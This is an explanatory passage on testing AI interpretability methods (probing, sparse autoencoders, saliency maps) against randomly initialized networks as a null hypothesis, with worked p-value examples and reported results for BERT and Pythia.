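*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalizes the randomization test to other ways of explaining networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In a standard analysis, part of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

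The paper proposes treating a randomized network as a null hypothesis, the assumption that a finding needs to beat. A researcher chooses a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits, calculates it for the trained network, and repeats the whole analysis on B networks with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks whose T is at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, three of which do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible p-value with B random networks is 1/(B + 1), so a researcher needs at least 19 of them to reach 0.05.

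The paper demonstrates the test on probing, which trains a simple classifier to predict some property of a text from a network's internal activations. If the classifier succeeds, researchers often conclude that the network represents that property. The experiments used 100 random networks for each of three properties:

| Property | Compared with guessing or a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
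|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer does better | No layer does significantly better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Layers do better, the middle ones most | Only the middle layers do significantly better |
| Location of a named place (Pythia) | Even the input embeddings do better | The final layers do significantly better |

For film reviews, a classifier could find about as much information about sentiment in an untrained network as in BERT. This doesn't mean that BERT's layers contain none. Random layers still pass on which words are in the review, and words such as "terrible" are informative by themselves. For place names, the random networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words, so the test measured only what the later layers added.

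*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* overstates the case when it says that no such artifacts can remain with full randomization, since a test at the 5% level still passes up to 5% of networks that have learned nothing. Testing 12 layers separately would produce at least one false positive up to 46% of the time if the tests were independent, which is the same multiple-testing problem as in the dead salmon study. The paper itself calls beating a random network a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may all beat it.

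Researchers have also used random networks to check sparse autoencoders, which try to break a language model's activations down into many features that people can interpret, such as "text about France". *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights and found features that an automated scoring procedure rated about as interpretable as those from trained models. A likely reason is that text has its own structure, which random layers pass on just as random convolutional layers pass on edges. Finding interpretable features is therefore not enough to show that a model learned them.

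For saliency maps, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests setting T to the correlation between a map's scores and the measured effects of changing the input. With this T, the test can reject a correct map. For the model 2x1 − x2 at input (3, 1), gradient times input gives (6, −1), and blacking out the pixels one at a time lowers the output by 6 and −1. The correlation is 1, but it is also 1 for almost any random weights, because the map is correct for those models too. The map therefore fits the trained model no better than the random ones, and p is close to 1.

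The comparison in *GNN-VIEW* suggests that a better statistic is how little a network's map resembles the other networks' maps. If the trained network's map resembled the others least among 101 networks, p would be 1/101. With only five random networks, p could not fall below 1/6, or about 0.17, however different the trained network's map was.
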